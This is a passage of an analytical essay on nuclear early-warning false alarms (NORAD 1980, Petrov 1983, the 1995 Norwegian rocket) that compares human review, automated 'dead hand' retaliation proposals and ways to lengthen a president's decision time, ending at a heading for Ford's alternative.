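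The error recurred on June 6, after NORAD had put its computers back in the June 3 configuration in the hope of reproducing it. NORAD gave its formal "no" about three and a half minutes after the first false display. SAC had already sent its crews to their aircraft again, and it took 17 minutes to end its alert.

SAC's behavior makes more sense given that the duty officer was under instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, which left him nothing to judge at that step. The arrangement is defensible, because engines can be shut down and bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. After June, the Air Force turned this automatic response into a review simply by requiring him, under most conditions, to first compare the sensors' direct data with NORAD's.

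Officials disagreed about how dangerous the episode had been, although no president had to make a decision. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been at all close to nuclear war. Auditors at the GAO (1985), which works for Congress, later told a committee that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because the senators meant launching missiles and the auditors meant reactions in general.

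### Stanislav Petrov in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control center for Soviet early-warning satellites, south of Moscow, when a siren went off and a screen lit up with the word "launch". He recalled in his interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The computer then reported four more launches and changed its message to "missile strike".

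No rule limited how long Petrov could think, but he knew that any time he took would leave the leadership with less. The London institute Chatham House cites an estimate of eight to 15 minutes for all the checks. Petrov told the Washington Post that he decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. About 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded, he knew he had been right.

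His evidence was uneven. A check of the equipment and software found no fault, which if anything supported the alarm. Operators watching the satellites' pictures saw no missiles, but by some accounts poor viewing conditions made that check unreliable. He also said in an Associated Press interview, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), that ground radar had not confirmed a launch. That was weak evidence of a false alarm, because radar could not have detected real American missiles so soon after launch.

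His better reasons came from information that the computer did not have. An American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with almost everything it had. He also knew that the satellite system, which had entered service only the previous December, had flaws. Even the strength of the alert bothered him, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get the top rating, and he doubted that one could have passed them all under those conditions. The satellite had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. His reasoning looks a lot like expertise as Klein describes it, since he was an engineer who recognized how a machine behaves when something is wrong with it.

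Petrov correctly told his superiors that the computer's warning was false, but he probably did not prevent a nuclear war, although popular accounts often say he did. The alarm seems to have gone up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels above him would have assessed it, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). Podvig thinks they would probably have recognized it as false without him. At worst, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything. Soviet plans then called for waiting until warheads exploded on Soviet territory before launching.

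Petrov's own explanation is hard to square with the view that training prepares people to judge a warning. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders, and that any of them would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, the system worked because of who happened to be on shift. Podvig gives a contrary example from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed it. The others recognized the order as an error, so skepticism toward machines can't have been rare among Soviet officers. But the example doesn't show how many of them would have obeyed a genuine order.

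### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew toward the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometers, where a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula tracked it. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was much bigger than any that had flown from the site before. The warning system appears to have raised an alarm.

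President Boris Yeltsin announced the day after the launch that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects Russian leaders in a crisis, to talk to his commanders. If he did, this would be the only one of the four cases in which a warning reached a head of state for a decision. Podvig doubts that he did. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked that same day. Nobody has reliably established who dismissed the alarm, on what evidence, or how long it took. In no account did Yeltsin issue the preliminary command.

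So the case provides little evidence of how well people judge warnings, though writers often cite it for that purpose. It does show the limits of dual phenomenology. The radar was working properly and the rocket was real, so a satellite watching the site would have detected the launch too. Two of the four American Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980 also concerned real objects. One was called over a falling rocket body and the other over a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles. In such cases more sensors can establish the object's path, but learning its purpose may depend on a phone call or on someone forwarding a notice.

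### Objections and replies

One objection is that we see only the cases that ended well. If a crew had mistaken a false alarm for a real attack and a nuclear war had followed, there might be no one left to report it. The sample is also small. Even if every serious alarm had a one-in-ten chance of leading to catastrophe, five in a row would end harmlessly 59 percent of the time.

The best reply is to look at failures short of war, which people survive and record. If crews often mistook false alarms for attacks, some alarms should have gone most of the way to a launch before anyone stopped them. By 1980 the Americans had never held a Missile Attack Conference, the stage that brings in the president, and no Soviet or Russian leader is known to have issued the preliminary command on a false alarm. The selection also hides successes, since an alarm that a crew dismisses in ten seconds leaves little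 trace. On May 28, 1980, the chip had shown 2,020 missiles at SAC for six seconds. Nobody called a conference, and people remember it only because of what happened in June. But secrecy weakens this reply, particularly for the Soviet Union, where most of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews.

Another objection is that Petrov, the main example for this view, said he was only "50/50", but being uncertain is not the same as choosing at random. A doctor may start from a test result reported as certain, examine the patient carefully, and conclude that the chance of cancer is even. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence also means that neither Petrov's doubts nor the certainty of the American crews in 1980 shows how well they judged.

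An officer who reports "false alarm" whenever he thinks the odds are 50/50 will sometimes do so during a real attack. If his country plans to ride out an attack before retaliating, the mistake does little additional harm, because the explosions will reveal it. If his country relies on launch on warning, it could lose its land-based missiles. Petrov's judgment, which was good enough for the system he worked in, might not have been good enough for the American one.

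The strongest objection seems to be that officers who dismiss a false alarm in calm times might believe it in a crisis. Podvig says Soviet officers could dismiss alarms partly because they believed a nuclear war would follow a long crisis. During a crisis, the same belief would make an alarm more credible. Borning, like the writer in *The Nation*, expects officers under great tension to be less ready to blame the computer. He gives an example from the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. One American general reportedly feared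 that the combination would trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack.

Defenders can reply that September 1983 was a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard at the start of the month, and Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of an American first strike since 1981. Petrov still thought a sudden attack unlikely, but his is only one case. A better reply is that some evidence doesn't depend on politics. A crisis doesn't change what satellites and radars have detected, so the check that exposed the false missiles in June 1980 should still work about as well. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles depends more on politics. It would be much less reassuring if the two countries were already fighting and a limited strike were plausible.

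Even the sensor check is less reliable in wartime, because a blank screen might mean that the enemy has damaged the sensor. Hart and Goldwater also worried about deliberate confusion. They asked whether crews so good at spotting bad data could have handled a real attack that began with bad data, but they left the question open.

The check also requires someone who can see the sensors' data without the computer's interpretation. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project asks what would have happened in June 1980 if SAC's screen had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment of the situation instead of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if the people there didn't know how the system had reached its assessment. The fictional sergeant at Buckley has the same problem because he has lost his raw data.

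All of this evidence concerns crews, who handle warnings every day and have the conditions for skill at least partly in place. A president has no comparable practice and must decide how to respond to an attack, not whether the sensors are right. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping these two jobs separate. They found no one in the Defense Department who wanted to combine them, because the jobs involve different considerations and would both fall at a moment of "incredible tension and pressure." Even when a crew gives the president a correct warning, the president may have only a few minutes left to choose a response.

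## The view that the human decision is made in advance

Some writers hold that the real deliberation takes place over years, as officials write, debate and revise war plans, rules of engagement and firing criteria. On this view, the person facing the deadline, such as a president with a few minutes to choose a response, may only have to apply a decision that people have already made, much as a driver who brakes at a red light doesn't reconsider whether to obey traffic signals.

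People accept decisions made in advance in other settings. They use wills to decide who will inherit their property after they die. A doctor who follows an unconscious patient's earlier instruction not to resuscitate is carrying out the patient's decision. Engineers program reactors to shut down automatically when a reading passes a limit, and people accept this even though the operators have no time to think.

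These arrangements guard against mistakes differently, though. An executor waits for proof of death, and a doctor checks that the patient is in the condition the instruction describes. The reactor shuts down on instrument readings alone, which is sensible because a needless shutdown costs only money. Launch on warning has to be nearly as fast as the reactor shutdown, but it is as irreversible as letting the patient die.

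The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2024) give the most detailed version of this view in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They propose that each new president meet with advisers in peacetime, consider a range of possible first strikes and choose a response to each. If a warning came, a computer would show the president the option closest to the earlier choice. They point out that a president now would have less than ten minutes to decide, might spend them on the way to a bunker, and would never have practiced, because presidents don't take part in the regular exercises. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, describes the change as a move from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct".

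### Kavka's paradox

An advance decision settles the matter only if the person sticks to it, and there is an old argument that a president who stopped to think would not. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation must intend to carry out the threat, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. But it also knows that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and keep them from dominating the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of civilians, and the fallout might wipe out the human race.

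Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of an attack over some period is 10 percent if N does not intend to retaliate and 1 percent if it does. The attack would kill 100 million people, and retaliation would kill another 100 million. Forming the intention then reduces the expected deaths from 10 million to 2 million. But once an attack has happened, retaliation raises the deaths from 100 million to 200 million and saves nobody.

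Kavka's paradox is mainly about morality, but there is a parallel paradox about rationality, in which it may be rational to want the intention to retaliate but irrational to act on it. Anthony Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* that striking back after a nuclear attack would not serve even a country's own interest. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon adds that rational agents cannot intend to retaliate if doing so would worsen their own and their group's prospects.

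According to Kavka, a rational and good person also cannot form the intention to retaliate through willpower alone. A rational intention has to rest on reasons for the act, and here all the good reasons are for having the intention rather than for retaliating. To form it, he would have to become someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. Alternatively, he could hand the retaliation over to people who already have those priorities, or to a machine programmed to retaliate.

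This gives planners a reason to prefer a short deadline, because time for deliberation could weaken the threat. A president with an hour to reflect might see that retaliation would save nobody, and refuse. An adversary who was sure of that refusal would have nothing to fear, and in the example the chance of an attack would return to 10 percent.

But refusing takes no longer than approving, and a president could have worked out the case against retaliation years earlier, so hurrying him doesn't prevent a refusal. That would require taking the decision away from him. The example also assumes that every warning is true. If N's commitment sometimes led to a launch on a false alarm, and the resulting war killed 200 million people, the commitment would cause more deaths than it prevented once the chance of such a launch exceeded 4 percent over the same period.

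Philosophers also disagree about whether reflection would reverse the plan. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) contrasts Kavka and David Lewis, who treat whether to make a threat and whether to carry it out as separate questions, with David Gauthier, who holds that carrying out a rational threat needs no separate justification. If Gauthier is right, a rational president would follow the plan however long he thought about it. Extra time would then not weaken deterrence, and he could use it to check whether the attack was real.

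Lewis suggests in *Devil's Bargains* that it might be possible to deter an attack without intending to retaliate. Kavka granted that bluffing is usually promising and that few real situations would therefore meet his conditions. He thought the nuclear balance might be one of them, because strategists often wrote that only a real intention to retaliate would deter.

### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

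The economist Thomas Schelling had already suggested a way to make such threats believable. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to get him back. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It is believable because the other climber only has to believe that he might fall by accident.

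If a risk of retaliation is enough, a president who might refuse doesn't ruin the threat. Let G be what an attacker would gain if there were no retaliation, L what he would lose if there were, and p the chance of retaliation. The attack is a bad bet when

p × L > (1 − p) × G, that is, when p > G / (G + L)

If the loss from retaliation would be 99 times the gain from an attack, any chance of retaliation above 1 percent makes the attacker's expected loss greater than the expected gain. Giving a president time to think would therefore do little to weaken deterrence against an all-out attack, unless it made refusal to retaliate nearly certain. It could weaken deterrence more where the attacker expects a large gain and a bearable loss, or where retaliation was already hard to believe in.

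Schelling's method is also dangerous, because the risk has to be real. The climber at the edge may actually fall, and a government that makes a mistaken launch more likely in order to look resolute may actually launch by mistake. Schelling also used the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car wins if the other driver sees it in time. A government that automates nuclear retaliation similarly gives up its ability to back down.

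### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a thing. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. In a crisis, officials would switch it on. Sensors would then monitor for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected these signs and the system had lost contact with the leadership, the next step was to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart, and Blair (1993) later identified the launches as an exercise of this system.

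Accounts differ on whether a person has to approve the launch of the command rockets. Blair described a machine that could launch thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead or out of action. In the journalist David Hoffman's account, three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker would have to decide. He gave this account in his 2009 book on the system and in interviews, which The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise describe a system that passes launch authority to a lower-level official. Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt report in the Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021) that Russia announced in 2011 that it had reactivated Perimeter, and insists a human is always in control.

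On either account, Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions rather than launching on warning, and explosions are much harder to mistake than a satellite signal. According to Hoffman, the Soviets thought it would help a leader who did not know whether missiles were really coming, because he could switch the system on and leave the decision to the officers in the bunker. Lowther and McGiffin likewise think it gave Soviet leaders a chance to absorb a first strike and still be able to retaliate. Such an advance decision takes pressure off the person who gets the warning, since a false alarm would lead him at most to turn the system on. The officers in the bunker would still face a terrible choice, but they would know that something had exploded.

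The United States has no equivalent, although one of its procedures sounds similar. American missile crews must send their missiles a stand-down message every six hours. If a crew fails to respond within ten minutes, the missiles begin monitoring for a launch command from an airborne command post. They still need a valid code to launch, so a crew's silence alone cannot launch them.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

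Lowther and McGiffin first called for an automated American system in August 2019, in an article that the US Air Force's Air University also carries as *America Needs a Dead Hand*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were reducing the time the president would have to decide, perhaps to six minutes at most. They considered four remedies: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence indicated a coming attack, weapons that would put adversaries under the same time pressure, and a command system based on artificial intelligence. The AI would detect an attack and choose among responses that the president had already approved. Lowther and McGiffin were more modest about this proposal than their title suggests. They wrote that AI was "no panacea", that it could not learn nuclear war by repeated play as it had learned the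 board game Go, and that the shrinking time concerned them more than which remedy the country adopted.

The 2024 version has a manual and an automatic mode. In manual mode, the computer processes early-warning data faster than the present system and can remind the president of the earlier choice, but the president still gives the order. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. The system would then detect incoming weapons, find which of the president's chosen responses most closely matches the attack, and authorize it. To guard against false warnings, several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each finding, and a person would step in if they did not. Infrared satellites and radars would continue to check each other.

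Lowther and McGiffin say this design avoids giving AI the authority to decide. That is true of the manual mode, but in automatic mode, as long as the algorithms agree, no person judges whether the warning is true or whether the closest response is close enough. Using algorithms of different design should expose processing errors, but they could all be wrong if they used the same bad data. They might all have classified the exercise data of November 1979 as a real attack. The automatic mode would also respond while weapons were still in flight, when the president might be alive and able to decide, whereas Perimeter responds only after explosions.

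The proposal drew mostly critical replies. In *Strangelove redux* (2019), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Matt Field saw "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Depp and Scharre objected that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that Stanislav Petrov used in 1983 when he judged that five missiles were too few for a real attack.

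Lowther replied in October 2019 that skeptics expect machines to be perfect but forgive people for stress, groupthink and bias. Onderco and Zutt agree that critics tend to assume that human judgment is good, and they note that some leaders are drawn to risk. The senior policymakers they interviewed still expected that humans would always make the launch decision. Lowther also argued that layers of protection have kept the world from nuclear mistakes, and that an AI system would need layers too. This is a good argument for adding algorithms to the people who review warnings now, but a poor one for the automatic mode, because that mode removes a layer.

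### Experiments on automated threats

If human deliberation weakens a threat, the people threatened should find an automated threat more convincing. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps the final decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

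In the first experiment, the researchers told respondents explicitly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They dropped that wording from the other two because a real system might include an override. Each citizen saw one version of the threat, and each member of Parliament saw both, in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

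| Sample | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened | Support for intervening anyway | Belief that Russia might use one by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

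Of the groups surveyed, the members of Parliament are closest to the people a government would be trying to frighten. They thought Putin and the computer about equally likely to carry out the threat, but were less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, with which nobody can bargain, or may have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters. Making the threat explicit increased its credibility more than automating it did. When Putin issued only a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, the members put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent.

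In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects of 9 to 13 percentage points meaningful but modest. They also note that survey respondents were told the system existed. A real government would have to convince its adversary of that without revealing the source code, and it would be tempted to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building such systems.

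The experiments give the argument from Kavka's paradox only limited support. They concern a threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia, which is harder to believe than a threat to answer a nuclear attack, so automation could add more credibility than it would in ordinary deterrence. Even so, the members of Parliament did not think that leaving a human in charge made the threat less likely to be carried out. The surveys also compared a person with a machine and did not test the effect of hurrying the person.

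### Unforeseen attacks, false warnings and changes of mind

Planners can decide in advance only about cases they have thought of. A president who had chosen one response to a thousand missiles and another to a single missile might have no suitable response to five, the number reported to Petrov, but a computer would still pick the closest match. Defenders can reply that the plan should forbid a launch in any case not on the list, and that a hurried person would hardly handle a surprise better. That rule would be sensible, but someone would still have to notice that the case was unusual. The operators of June 1980 did notice, although their checklists had no entry for a machine they didn't trust. An attacker who learned what was on the list could also plan an attack that was not on it.

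False warnings are a deeper problem. Under a plan to "retaliate if attacked", somebody must still find out before the deadline whether an attack is happening. A plan to "retaliate if the sensors report an attack" removes that task, but anyone who adopts it accepts in advance every false report the sensors produce. Such a plan is a rubber stamp. At illustrative odds of 1 to 99 that a warning is real, it would lead to 99 mistaken launches for each warranted one. A judge in Johnson's case suggested that installing the system is itself a decision to fight a nuclear war in certain events. If so, those events would include some false alarms.

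Defenders of deciding in advance argue that peacetime is the right time to choose how much risk of error to accept, as engineers do for reactors and aircraft. But those engineers have failure rates to work from, and nobody knows how often a missile-warning system would raise a convincing false alarm in a crisis. Defenders also propose choosing a condition that is hard to mistake, such as the nuclear explosions that Perimeter is designed to detect. That works much better, but it means giving up launch on warning.

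The view is more convincing about responsibility. People who spend years writing a firing rule, knowing that it may misfire, can fairly be held responsible for what it does, probably more fairly than an officer who has three minutes to decide. But their choice cannot depend on whether a particular warning is true, because they make it before the warning exists. A substantive review still needs someone to check the warning when it arrives. Advance planning can leave that person less to do by settling how to respond if the attack is real.

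A plan may also outlast the people who agreed to it, so Lowther and McGiffin would have each president choose afresh. In Britain, each new prime minister similarly writes letters telling the commanders of the missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Lowther and McGiffin admit it may seem implausible that a president would agree to choose responses in advance. They reply that nobody can know, because no president has had the option, and that taking part in realistic exercises would show presidents how bad the present arrangement is.

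It is harder to decide what should happen when the same president changes his mind. He made the earlier choice calmly, with advisers and time, whereas he may be panicking when he makes the later one, though by then he knows which country seems to be attacking and what led up to it. Wills and medical instructions avoid this conflict because people can revoke them while they can still decide, and the documents take effect only afterward. Perimeter follows the same pattern if it acts only for leaders who are dead or out of reach. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would act for a president who may be alive and watching the same warning. If he can't switch it off, it overrides whatever he now thinks, and if he can, he has the same few minutes to decide whether to do so.

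## The view that the timetable should be lengthened

The other three views take the president's few minutes to decide as given. People who hold the fourth view argue that governments chose this deadline. A warhead's flight time is fixed, but a government has to decide within it only if it wants to launch its silo missiles before the warhead lands. If it is willing to wait, its deadline depends on how long its weapons, its communications and someone with authority to use them would survive an attack, and it can improve the survival of all three. On this view, governments don't have to train better reviewers to cope with the short deadline, because they can lengthen it.

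Waiting also gives better evidence than a hurried reviewer could. Someone who waits until the predicted time of impact to see whether anything explodes needs no special skill to recognize a false alarm. Phillips illustrates the risk of relying on reviewers in *No Launch on Warning*. If one warning conference a year carried a 1 percent risk of a disastrous mistake, the chance of at least one disaster in 30 years would be 26 percent. The 1 percent is an assumption, but small risks do add up this way.

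Support for a longer timetable extends beyond disarmament campaigners. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) quotes Richard Perle, a hawkish Pentagon official under Reagan, who told Congress in 1982 that it was important to free the president from having to make such a decision in so few minutes.

### Doubts inside the government

American officials had been making the same argument for two decades. The National Security Archive cites a witness who recalled Defense Secretary Robert McNamara telling an Air Force general in 1962 that the United States would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office. McNamara said this would hold even if the country needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough would survive.

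The doubts became more pressing in the 1970s, when officials feared that new Soviet missiles could destroy the American silos. Paul Nitze, a hawkish arms negotiator, said in 1970 that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he thought the country might be forced into it. The alternatives he saw were to acquire the ability to strike first or to move all the missiles to sea. A Pentagon review panel reported the same year that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was under way until someone had confirmed nuclear explosions.

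In 1975 Carl Builder and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation recommended developing the ability to launch during an attack, because it would deter one. But they did not think the survival of land-based missiles was important enough to justify depending on it. At a National Security Council meeting that December, Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called the posture "accident prone". Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials were more interested in keeping Moscow uncertain, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage "if we appear irrational to the Soviets in this regard".

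Defense Department analysts concluded in 1978 that launching under attack was not a workable way to keep the missile force effective. The president and every potential successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly, and authority would have to pass to a successor very quickly if nobody could reach the president. Officials reviewing nuclear targeting then recommended the option only as an interim measure that could not substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

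The interim measure entered the war plan on October 1, 1979, and the United States still has it. In the 1980s planners extended it from land-based missiles to bombers and submarine missiles, because the Strategic Air Command had persuaded Defense Secretary Harold Brown that land-based missiles alone would not achieve the plan's objectives. Submarines at sea don't have to fire early to survive, so by then vulnerable silos were no longer the only reason for the deadline.

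### Ways to lengthen the decision

The simplest proposal is to ride out an attack and decide afterward, which could give a president hours or longer. In one sense this is already American policy. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy described US forces as "postured to withstand an initial attack" and said the country did not rely on launching under attack. But the administration kept that option, and critics want a president to give it up.

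Phillips would keep the missiles ready to fire and change only the orders. If a warning looked real, crews would prepare to launch, and the president would decide in advance whether to retaliate if the attack proved genuine. The military might then send half of the launch code to the silos, and send the rest only if sensors detected a nuclear explosion at the predicted time. If there was no explosion, the order would lapse. The president would still have only minutes to choose a response, but ordering retaliation on a false alarm would no longer start a war.

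"Decide under attack" is similar to Phillips's scheme. Falcone and colleagues take the idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president orders a delayed strike, chooses which forces will take part, and can change or cancel the order as more evidence comes in. The main difference is that if communications failed, the silos in Phillips's scheme would receive no further signal and the strike would lapse, whereas under decide under attack it could still go ahead, since the purpose is to make retaliation possible even if the president is dead or out of contact.

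An incident Phillips describes suggests that this difference could matter a great deal. On the night of November 24, 1961, the Strategic Air Command lost contact with NORAD and all three missile-warning radar sites at once. The communication lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a small fire had interrupted them. Officers learned there had been no attack only by radioing a bomber that happened to be flying near the radar in Greenland. If a false warning had come just before the fire, and the president had responded with a delayed order, the cancellation might not have gotten through. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge a version of this danger, in which an enemy fakes a warning and then cuts communications. They reply that the delay would leave time to use other channels, as the officers did in 1961.

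Taking missiles off alert, or de-alerting, makes a quick launch physically impossible. If the missiles need hours of preparation, a president gains nothing by deciding in minutes. Crews could pile earth and rocks on the silo lids, pin open a switch in a place that takes time to reach, remove guidance equipment, or store the warheads somewhere else. The Air Force improvised something like the first method on January 10, 1984, when a faulty computer signaled that a Minuteman missile was starting to launch itself and security forces hurried to park a truck on top of its silo.

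A government could also give up its silo missiles and rely on its submarines, as Nitze suggested. General James Mattis argued before he became defense secretary in 2017 that the United States did not need silo missiles, because no enemy could detect American submarines.

Another idea is to fit missiles with radio-controlled self-destruct devices, so that the deadline for a final decision comes after launch. Ford reports that Soviet submarine missiles carried such devices, for use early in flight if a missile went off course. But an enemy would try to learn the destruct codes. It would also see the launch, and might fire back before it knew the missiles had destroyed themselves.

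### How many missiles would survive

The cost of waiting depends partly on how many silo missiles an attack would destroy. *Launch Under Attack*, by Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in War on the Rocks, simulates Russian attacks on all 400 American silos, using published data on missile accuracy and silo hardness. A silo protects its missile against anything but an almost direct hit, so even modest aiming errors leave many missiles intact. Montoya and Kemp ran each attack 10,000 times with assumptions that unrealistically favored Russia. No missile failed, no warhead was a dud, and no explosion disturbed the warheads that arrived after it.

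With one warhead aimed at each silo, about 205 of the 400 missiles survived. In the largest attack, Russia used every ballistic missile it had deployed, aiming three warheads at 214 of the silos and four at the other 186. About 102 missiles survived. Increasing the attack from 400 warheads to 1,386 therefore destroyed only about 103 more missiles.

Montoya and Kemp argue that the 102 missiles left after an all-out Russian attack could do the work that a plan to launch on warning would give to 100. If the United States launched all 400 missiles on warning, it would want to hit 126 Russian silos and 12 bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. Montoya and Kemp assume one aim point per silo, two per base and two warheads for each aim point. These targets take 300 missiles, which leaves 100 for other targets, such as leadership and industry. After an all-out Russian attack, the weapons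 that made the silos and bases important would be gone, so the surviving missiles could all be used for the other targets.

This comparison works because the attack that destroys the most American missiles also uses up the Russian ones. It works less well for the smaller attack, in which Russia would fire only 400 warheads and have nearly 1,000 left. After setting aside 100 of its 205 surviving missiles for other targets, the United States could cover only about 50 Russian silos at two warheads each. To cover more, it would need its submarines, which carry about 1,000 warheads. Montoya and Kemp treat the submarines as an extra, but they might be essential against a limited attack.

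The result also depends on estimates of missile accuracy. Ford wrote in 2010 that more accurate missiles had long since eroded hopes that silos would survive. Montoya and Kemp answer that the United States could bring back launch under attack if Russian weapons became accurate enough to threaten the silos. They give the same answer to the possibility that someone learns to find submarines, for which they see no evidence.

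### What waiting could cost

Defenders of the present posture care more about what an attacker would expect than about how many missiles would survive. Strategic Command has argued that missiles able to respond quickly complicate an opponent's plans for a first strike, because the opponent can't count on destroying them on the ground. Montoya and Kemp reply that the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so the option to launch on warning makes retaliation more likely only when the warning is false. They assume somebody could still give the order after an attack, which many defenders doubt.

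The best statement of this doubt comes from Bruce Blair, a critic of launch on warning. As Ford recounts, Blair argued that both superpowers had spent heavily on weapons that could survive an attack and much too little on the command posts and communications needed to use them. He estimated that by the early 1970s, the United States could have controlled at most half of the weapons that survived a Soviet attack. If so, a count of surviving missiles greatly overstates the country's ability to retaliate. Blair concluded that neither side could really choose to ride out an attack, and that leaders would feel strong pressure to launch on warning whatever their official policy was.

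But a fast decision may not solve this problem either. In 1981, defense officials in the Reagan administration found that Soviet submarine missiles could strike the command system 3.5 minutes after the first one broke the surface. No combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The vulnerability of command links is therefore a reason to doubt launch on warning as well as riding out an attack, and it is a better argument for spending money on the links.

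An attacker could also kill the president before he decides. Both conditional schemes try to address this by getting his decision first and carrying it out later. The Soviet Perimeter system followed similar logic. Blair objected that a plan to wait even for the first explosions leaves out their effect on communications. Phillips replied that an attacker would have to disable the whole force, across widely separated sites, within about a minute of the first explosion, and that seawater would protect the submarines from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere. These obstacles seem enough to deter a sane attacker, but they give less assurance that the silo missiles would get their final order.

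Ford sets out another objection to de-alerting. In 1914 Germany's war plan required it to achieve its main objectives before Russia finished mobilizing, so a decision to mobilize was close to a decision for war. Two countries that had taken their missiles off alert could face the same pressure in a crisis. Each would fear that the other was putting its missiles back on alert first, and whichever finished first would have a reason to attack while the other was still unready.

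Inspection might not help, because a country that saw the other take the first step toward restoring alert would begin restoring its own, and a country that couldn't see would suspect the other of keeping some missiles secretly ready. Some methods of taking weapons off alert would also create new targets, such as warhead depots and submarines that had to return to port to load their weapons. Obama had promised as a candidate to take weapons off hair-trigger alert, but his administration kept the existing alert posture in its 2010 policy review, on the ground that an adversary might be tempted to attack before the United States had finished re-alerting.

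Advocates of de-alerting sometimes cite 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union took thousands of warheads off alert. Ford thinks this is a poor precedent because neither country wanted to keep most of those weapons. Blair had a better answer, proposing to keep some forces ready and make the inactive ones very hard to destroy, so that losing a race to put weapons back on alert would not be fatal.

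The danger of a race comes from altering the weapons, so it has little bearing on Phillips's plan or on "decide under attack." Both leave the missiles as ready as they are now, and nobody would have to rush to restore them. An adversary couldn't verify such a change in orders, but Phillips counts this as an advantage, because an attacker who wasn't sure that the United States had stopped launching on warning could not safely base a plan on it.

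### Ford's alternative

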